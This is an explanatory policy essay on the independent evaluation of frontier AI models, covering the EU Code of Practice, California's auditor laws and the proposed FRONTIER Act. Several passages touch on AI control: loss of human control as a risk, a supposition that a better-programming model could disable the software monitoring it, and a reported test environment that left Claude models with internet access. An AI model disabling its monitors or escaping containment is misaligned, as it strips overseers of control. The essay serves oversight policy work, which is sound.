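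An audit at a higher level can provide less current evidence about a model's abilities. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the developer may release a new model before it ends. A three-week AAL-1 test of the new model would then be better evidence of what that model can do, though the longer audit would still reveal more about how the company makes release decisions. AAL-3 monitoring is meant to provide both kinds of evidence, but according to the paper, nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new assessment. Until there is agreement, continuous monitoring could produce data without a clear point at which the old conclusion expires.

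### When developers call in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its members do or are considering, and sets no requirements. Developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how thorough the assessment should be, depending on the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. According to the report, outside assessment is especially valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when the testing requires highly specialized or classified knowledge. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough.

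There is a reasonable argument for this discretion. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the riskiest models. The developer also knows when a model is close enough to its final form to be worth testing, while an outsider who insisted on an early date might spend weeks testing a checkpoint that nobody would use.

But the developer's own tests determine how close a model appears to be to a threshold. If the developer's staff elicit the model's capabilities poorly, it will look less capable than it is, and the developer may decide that it needs little outside testing. Outside evaluators would then be absent when they could have corrected a serious mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* would reduce this problem by having every frontier system audited to at least AAL-1 as standard practice, whatever its scores on the developer's own tests.

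The Frontier Model Forum divides outside work into three kinds. An assessor can confirm the developer's results by repeating tests or reviewing the reasoning behind them. It can also examine the same safety claims with its own methods, or add expertise the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for the developer to use internally. The Forum allows developers to combine these roles and does not require different assessors to fill them. An organization that designed the biology test and later confirmed its quality would be checking its own work, which the SEC's rules are meant to prevent.

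The report treats independence mainly as independence of judgment and method, and contains no rules on shares, fees or previous jobs. It says that suitably separate and expert staff inside the company can carry out open-ended assessments, in which the tester chooses the methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* rejects this for audits because it considers a company's internal audit department not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. An internal team may well find more problems than an outsider with four days and limited access, but the public would have to trust the company to report what the team found.

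### What makes an evaluator qualified

The AEF-1 conditions described above cover how evaluators work and whom they depend on, so an organization could meet all of them and still be bad at testing models. The other two documents cover skill in more detail, and both require knowledge of the subject as well as of AI. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A cybersecurity specialist can judge whether an exercise resembles a real attack or is just a puzzle. People who combine this knowledge with a deep understanding of AI are rare, and the report calls for dedicated training.

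Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for particular risks, so no single organization would need every skill. A large professional services firm, for example, could manage the interviews and records while a small AI group tested the model. This would let more organizations take part, but the lead auditor would still need to know enough to recognize a weak test.

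Evaluators must also be skilled at elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they may need a version of the model with limited safety training, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors test versions without safeguards to estimate the worst case. Both documents call for some form of accreditation, but neither names a test that an evaluator must pass to prove its skill. An evaluator could provide some evidence of that skill by first testing an older model with well-known abilities. If it failed to elicit those, a low score for a new model would be only weak evidence that the new model lacked the abilities tested.

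The Frontier Model Forum says assessors must show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it, and that developers should provide only the minimum necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for much deeper access, with precautions such as monitored computers and work on the developer's premises. It also says developers should not view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

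Some researchers are trying to establish which evaluation practices experts agree on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of published practices, with two reviewers at each step to limit personal bias. The paper acknowledges that the review may underrepresent new or marginal views because it favors highly cited work. The findings were to inform a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Such a study can show where developers, auditors and regulators differ. Agreement among them would make a practice easier to adopt, but would not prove that it detects dangerous abilities.

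An evaluator also has to contain the model during the test. If a model practicing cyberattacks can reach the internet, it might damage a stranger's computer, or spoil the result by looking up the answers. Anthropic reported that in July 2026 a misconfigured third-party test environment had left Claude models with internet access. Even an evaluator with excellent security experts and an ideal set of tasks can make this mistake.

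Existing guidance covers containment less than secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments mainly to prevent leaks, theft and sabotage, and to stop the developer from interfering. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still has to develop secure environments for testing dangerous capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten government members, has published best practices for third-party evaluators, but leaves the setup of isolated environments for AI agents to other documents.

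The deeper access that auditors want makes this gap more serious, because a model without safeguards is most likely to do harm if it escapes the test environment. The contract could state whether the developer or the evaluator must check the environment before each run. Whoever is responsible could try to reach the internet from inside it, and someone else could watch its connections during the test and have the authority to stop the run.

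## The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the standards that evaluators, auditors and developers have written for themselves, but developers can use it to show that they comply with an EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft the Code and published the final version in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers who may evaluate the most advanced models and when developers must renew the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, reproduces the chapter online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

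### Whom the chapter covers and what signing does

The chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to address this, for instance by updating the threshold.

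Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The chapter describes in detail one way to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, developers can rely on the Code until the EU adopts technical standards, which could take three years or more.

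A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties. It may show that it complies in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta would still have to address outside testing, because the Commission regards external evaluators as a key element of the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risks. A developer that used only its own staff would therefore need a good explanation.

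### The duty to use outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so an outside test of a model's hacking ability does not satisfy the duty for biological weapons. Every signatory must consider at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

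These tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the EU market. The signatory describes the results in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The signatory must also explain its choice of evaluator and supply any reports the evaluator has made available. The evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings.

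An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. It must also have appropriate information security and, if it needs to see commercial secrets, agree to protect them. The chapter gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. These examples are only indicative. A biologist with a relevant PhD but no experience of testing AI models could not meet the requirements alone.

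The chapter's glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, supported by contractual safeguards and "suitable conflict of interest policies". The definition includes no rule about relatives, no specific ban on owning shares and no cooling-off period. The SEC's rules would disqualify an auditor whose sister became finance chief of the company he audits. Under the Code, whether an individual evaluator in the same position was disqualified would depend largely on his organization's own policy and on whether the AI Office thought that policy suitable.

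"Financial dependence" is also hard to apply without a numerical threshold. An organization that gets 2% of its income from a developer is probably not dependent on it, and one that gets 60% probably is, but many specialist groups could fall in between. The definition also covers only the developer under evaluation. A group that depended on a competitor would meet that part of the definition, even though it might gain from a harsh result.

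Signatories must give evaluators adequate computing power, information, and whatever access the tests require, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning. They may not store or analyze the evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs unless the evaluator expressly agrees. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, but doesn't make it a required minimum. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra would be hard to justify by that measure, unless most of the preparation was already complete.

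Signatories may skip the outside tests for a risk if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators they identify. If the search fails, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A cautious developer might treat a score just below a capability threshold as exceeding it. Signatories must explain in the Model Report why they qualified for the exemption.

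This exemption gives developers a lot of discretion. The chapter does not define "early" or specify what a call must offer, so a developer could advertise a low fee and an unrealistic deadline, receive no suitable applications and report that nobody was available. The AI Office could detect this by asking for the text of the call and the replies, but the model might already be on the market by then, since a failed search does not in itself prevent a release.

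### When an earlier model's evidence is enough

Signatories may also skip outside tests if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the chapter calls the safe reference model. The comparison is again made separately for each risk, so a new model could be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons but still need it for cyberattacks.

A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Models on the market before the chapter's publication can qualify without these steps, but they are now too weak to be useful comparisons for frontier models. The developer must also know the reference model well, and it automatically meets this condition for a model it built. A competitor's model can qualify only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess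 that model in full, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a negligible difference, or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
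- No known difference in capabilities, behavior or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there is no other good reason to expect one.

It must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge, and justify the comparison in the Model Report.

Suppose a developer releases Model A in January, after outside evaluators have tested it for all four risks. In May it plans to release Model B, which is Model A with extra training in programming. Its benchmark scores are as follows:

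| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 71% |
| Dangerous biology | 62% | 62% |
| Hacking | 45% | 58% |

For biological weapons, the developer could probably reuse Model A's evidence for Model B, because the one-point gain in general ability may be measurement error or a minor increase. But the developer would have to check that the extra training had not made Model B more willing to answer dangerous questions. For cyberattacks, a 13-point gain is hard to call minor, so Model B would need a new outside test. Manipulation and loss of control would need separate comparisons. The comparison for loss of control could be difficult, because a model that is better at programming might also be better at disabling the software that monitors it.

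If the cyber evaluation takes 20 business days and the developer first needs a 20-day public call to find an evaluator, the two steps take eight weeks, almost half the time between the releases. The developer would have to open the call about nine weeks after releasing Model A, possibly before it had finished training Model B. A standing agreement with a qualified evaluator would avoid much of this delay.

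If the developer called Model B an update instead of a new model, it would still have to complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before release, because the chapter requires both when a deliberate change materially raises a model's capabilities. The developer may reuse the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, so the biology evidence might carry over in this case too.

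Suppose that in August researchers find a way of prompting Model A that makes it far more helpful with pathogens than the January tests suggested. If this gives reasonable grounds to think the biological risk is unacceptable, Model A loses its status as a reference for that risk. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the biology tests it skipped for Model B. Model B could therefore stay on the market until February, 13 months after Model A's release, without an outside biology test of its own. In the meantime, the chapter separately requires the developer to reassess a model when its safety case is in doubt, and to add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable.

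The basic idea of the exemption is sensible because a model weaker than a safe one is probably safe too. However, any mistake in the old evaluation carries over to the new model. Equal benchmark scores can also mislead when the test is too easy for the models, as part of AISI's cyber suite was for Mythos Preview. The reference model's evidence also has no fixed expiry date.

Small increases might also add up if each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next. The chapter seems to prevent this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and an exempt model has skipped part of it. But the text doesn't state this directly, so it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

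### When developers must renew the evidence

Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests, which can be automated and need not involve outsiders. The developer decides what triggers these tests and justifies its choice in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. A trigger could be a date, a certain amount of training, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

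A signatory must update the Model Report, and carry out a full assessment, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The chapter gives these examples:

- A condition that the developer had listed in advance as undermining its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities or behavior have changed materially, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
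- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Researchers have developed much better evaluation methods, or the old tests turn out to be a poor guide to how the model behaves outside them.

The last example means that evidence can go out of date even when neither the model nor its use has changed. Few of the other recency rules go this far. The SEC's age limits for accounts, for example, depend on the balance sheet date and not on whether audit methods have improved. But the developer is the first to decide whether a new method is good enough to undermine its earlier results, and it has an incentive to decide that the method isn't.

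If the developer itself makes a material change to the model, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the chapter does not define.

At least every six months, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on the most capable models it has on the market. The developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behavior and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. Because the six-month update is also based on a full assessment, it should include new outside tests wherever the old ones are no longer appropriate.

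Six months may be too long for a model that changes as fast as Mythos Preview did, so the event-based rules matter more than the deadline. The exception for an unchanged model is reasonable if someone also watches for better ways to elicit its capabilities.

As part of this monitoring, the chapter requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluations could help correct a weak pre-release test, but evaluators who need funding for staff would still have to find it elsewhere.

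The AI Office may not see the full evidence before the public can use the model. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer went ahead with the release and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision, but it need not include the evaluators' own reports. The public might see only a summary, and the developer need not publish one for a similarly safe or safer model.

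### Narrow exemptions and accredited evaluators

While the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for stricter rules in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface. They proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only when a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code gives a search of that length as an example, but it also has an exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which they had not proposed.

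Soder and Oueslati point out that EU law already requires outside checks for medical devices, some machines and the largest online platforms. In their view, small European companies would especially benefit, because they depend on models from much larger firms and lack the bargaining power to demand safety evidence themselves.

The main objection to a strict requirement is that there are too few evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, whose funding remained unsettled in the fall of 2026. A strict requirement could delay releases while developers wait for the same few teams, or encourage unqualified firms to offer superficial tests. Soder and Oueslati accept that the field is young, so they would allow an exemption for developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one. But they expect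 a firm requirement to create demand and give new evaluators a reason to enter the market.

By a rough calculation, the shortage appears serious but manageable. If ten developers each released two models a year and each model needed outside tests for four risks, they would need 80 evaluations. At 20 business days each, one team could do about 11 a year, so seven or eight teams could do them all. More would be needed in practice, because each team specializes in certain risks and developers often release models at about the same time. Still, the number is small enough that grants from the EU and its member states, which Soder and Oueslati also recommend, could substantially reduce the shortage.

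They also want the AI Office to accredit evaluators as competent, independent and able to protect secrets. Under California law and the proposed US FRONTIER Act, a government would likewise designate or license assessors. An official list would make the search exemption easier to police, since a developer that claimed to have found no evaluator would have to explain why the accredited groups were unavailable. A list drawn up too early could favor established groups and their methods. The AI Office could reduce that risk by accrediting evaluators for one systemic risk at a time and letting newcomers qualify through a practical test.

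### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU package of amendments, has postponed other parts of the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or border control, now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The package did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models, although models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

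The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Inadequate safety precautions can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

The Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that one set of requests covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission also sent them guidance on carrying out external evaluations. In October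 it was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 noted that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation. Unless the Commission publishes what it learns, outsiders won't know how often developers have relied on the exemptions.

The AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators, though it has not set up the accreditation that Soder and Oueslati wanted. In July 2026 it presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October report on the workshop, describes the aim as a system that rates external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office stresses that its views may change as the field develops.

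A scoring system would help developers predict whether the AI Office will accept their choice of evaluator, but it would not apply to everyone who tests models under the Act. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations and the scientific panel of 60 experts that supports enforcement. Panel members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This rule is stricter than the Code's definition of independence, which concerns only the developer under evaluation. If the AI Office applied the panel's rule to external evaluators, the rule would disqualify most of them, because they usually need a contract with the developer to get access.

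Another workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, asks whether these evaluators need extra qualifications, whether public tiers would be useful, and who could assign the tiers, with the AI Office as one possibility. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, which are standard in financial auditing but missing from the Code.

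The Commission's own tests could provide a check on both developers and their evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to model parameters and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than access. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100.

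More access would still leave some questions open. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still make important judgments about what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Model B's developer, for example, might have to state how large an increase in a benchmark score it considers minor, and the AI Office could then compare that figure with other developers'.

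## California's auditor laws and the FRONTIER Act

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to use outside evaluators but has no official list of who qualifies. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential by letting the state designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to submit to review by IVOs.

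### What counts as a covered AI audit

AB 1405 regulates "covered AI audits", which the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines as audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for its AI in order to comply with state law.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), one of the state laws in question, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before each release, an auditor who checks whether it did so is carrying out a covered AI audit. An evaluator who runs her own hacking test probably isn't, because she is examining the model's abilities rather than the company's controls.

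The drafting history supports this narrow reading. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains an earlier version of the bill that defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a model meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. Lawmakers replaced those words with the language on internal controls. The definition became broader in another respect. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an early draft of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state law. The final version has no such limit, so it also covers audits that a developer orders voluntarily.

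Some evaluations are hard to classify because they test a model in order to check a control. For example, an evaluator might attack a model's safeguards because the developer's framework relies on them, or rerun a biology test to find out whether the developer's testing process works. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may adopt regulations and could use them to specify how such evaluations are classified.

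AB 1405's independence rules apply only to covered AI audits. If a pure capability evaluation is not a covered audit, AB 1405 would not prevent a developer from hiring someone who left its staff last month to test whether its new model can help make a pathogen.

### Registration and reports

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registration mainly requires auditors to disclose the state laws under which they conduct audits, their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditors.

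AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it does not require the agency to test those skills before registering a firm. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

Each audit report must describe the work's limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. Many existing evaluation reports leave this out, so the rule should make the results easier to interpret. But the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must also sign and date a statement of compliance, but the required contents don't expressly include the model version or test dates. A report signed in December could therefore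 rest on evidence from June without making that obvious.

### Conflicts, former staff and relatives

AB 1405 has four main rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship by itself.
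- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company.
- An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the company employed that person in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

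Suppose an engineer runs a developer's internal biology tests until March 2029 and then joins a registered audit firm. The firm cannot assign him to audit those tests until March 2030. He could audit the developer's cybersecurity immediately, though, if he had played no significant part in it and had no other tie, such as shares he still owned, that broke the general rule.

After March 2030, he might even be able to audit tests he designed. The ban on reviewing one's own work has no time limit, but it applies to "the auditor", which would be the firm. The SEC's rule for former employees avoids part of this problem by excluding them from the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. California could similarly exclude people from audits of any control they built, for as long as the developer uses it.

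The law is weaker on auditors later working for the company they audited. An earlier draft would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after it ends. An auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid offending the company during the audit.

AB 1405 does not mention relatives, so family ties fall under the general rule. That rule should disqualify a lone auditor whose sister runs the developer, but not one whose sister works in its cafeteria. The law does not specify which jobs between these extremes would disqualify an auditor, or how many shares a relative may own. It is also unclear whose relatives count when the auditor is a firm with hundreds of employees. The SEC solves this problem by specifying which people in a firm its family rules cover. AB 1405 lets the agency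 adopt further professional standards on independence, so the agency could add a rule on relatives without a new law.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence requirements if they comply with California's accountancy law and their profession's own standards, including the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct. An accounting firm and a specialist AI group could therefore do the same audit under different conflict-of-interest rules, and a tie that disqualified one might not disqualify the other. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against the accountants.

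### What an IVO must show

SB 813 gives the agency a larger role in judging competence. Applicants for IVO status must document their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical experts, can assess a model's risks and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a cybersecurity lapse.

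An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. It must not depend on that company operationally or for management. The EU's definition of independence also rules out financial dependence, whereas under SB 813 the IVO is to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. An IVO that earned 60% of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California if the agency accepted its precautions. SB 813 requires IVOs to report relevant changes in their funding each year, which would let the agency see if an IVO was becoming more dependent on a developer.

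It is unclear whether a group that only runs capability evaluations could become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it also lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The criteria also refer to a model "in operation", which fits a released model better than one awaiting release. The agency could resolve both points when it writes the criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have input on who may assess them.

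### Old audits in applications and lawsuits

SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for example by accepting reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, as long as they also meet SB 813's own. The law sets no maximum age for these documents.

This provision applies only to the requirements of its own section, which mostly concern how an organization becomes and remains an IVO. A law firm's summary on Mondaq nevertheless predicts that it will save money for companies that have already paid for audits under other standards, after a check for gaps. If the agency does accept earlier work on a model, it could require the report to identify the checkpoint tested and explain why later changes don't matter. Otherwise, a report could meet every formal requirement while describing a model that is no longer in use.

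The same problem could arise in court. SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The Mondaq summary calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favor.

Earlier drafts offered developers much more protection than the enacted law. In one, certification by an approved private body would have been a defense to liability. A later draft would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Both protections would have applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury. The enacted law dropped these protections and the timing condition.

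Suppose an auditor approves a developer's controls in January, the developer gives its model web access in June, and someone uses the model to attack a hospital in October. The developer can point to the January audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never examined a model with web access. The court will decide how much weight to give the audit. This is a sensible way to treat old evidence in a single case, but it gives developers little guidance on when to renew an audit.

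An audit can also expose the developer to legal risk. AB 1405 requires the report to list deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. If a hospital sued the developer, its lawyers could use the report to show that the developer had known about a weakness and left it unfixed. Some developers may decide against a voluntary audit because of this risk.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

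Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. These are the dates in the laws and in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026):

| | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

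The Mondaq summary gives both May and December 2027 as dates for the registry, but the order sets the May deadline only for the IVO criteria. Auditors should therefore be able to register about 13 months before they have to.

The order also asked the agency for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on stricter laws, such as placing IVOs inside large developers to conduct periodic "audits and evaluations", or having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file. Four outside experts advised the agency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). One of them, Stanford professor Rob Reich, had been a senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute.

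The recommendations Newsom published on November 18 would make the system compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. This would bring the models themselves back into the law after SB 813's drafters took them out. Testing at each stage would also produce newer evidence than a single audit.

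CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further proposals, under which California would license IVOs and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. If the state made the assignments, an evaluator would be less likely to lose future work because of a harsh report.

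The group also suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would make every audit more expensive, which could work against the group's other recommendations. As long as audits are voluntary, developers could respond by ordering fewer or smaller ones. The surcharge would be less harmful if the state also set a minimum amount of testing.

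None of this is law yet. AVERI, the audit institute, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, but in the part of his statement that CalMatters quoted, his priorities were incident reporting and the power to shut models down, not independent testing.

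California's two laws do not set intervals, but an Illinois law and a Massachusetts bill do. Illinois has passed a law requiring a third party to report every year on whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The Massachusetts senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the bill, and as of September OpenAI supported a narrower version. Four months may be too long for cyber capabilities, as the quick changes in Mythos Preview showed. Still, a fixed interval limits how long a developer can go without a new test, even if the developer insists that nothing important has changed.

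### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Scott Franklin (R-Florida) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) among the original cosponsors. According to the sponsors' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports, independent audits and ongoing assessments. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

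Tiers based on size would keep costs down for small companies and concentrate scarce evaluators on the developers with the most capable models. But size is only a proxy for danger. A small company could specialize in biology or hacking, or give an existing model extra training that makes it more dangerous. A capability threshold would catch such a company more reliably, but someone would have to test its model first.

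Combining audits with ongoing assessments is a promising way to keep evaluations current. Auditors can examine a company's practices thoroughly, and ongoing assessments can cover a new checkpoint or tool before the next audit. How well this works will depend on which changes require a reassessment. The EU's Code lists examples of such changes but lets the developer make the first judgment about whether a change qualifies. A licensed assessor with continuing access would be better placed to make that judgment.

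Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's SB 813, so similarities between the two bills are not evidence of independent agreement. Fathom explains that the FRONTIER Act holds both developers and assessors to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government would license competing IVOs, let them improve their own methods, and revoke the license of any whose work proved unreliable.

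Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This gap is important because most of the significant risks in the Belfer Center's count drew no visible response, and licensing better evaluators would not change that by itself.

The bill could also shrink California's system. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. California defines a covered AI audit by the state laws a company must comply with. If federal law displaced SB 53, AB 1405 would remain in force, but frontier developers would have fewer state duties for a registered auditor to check.

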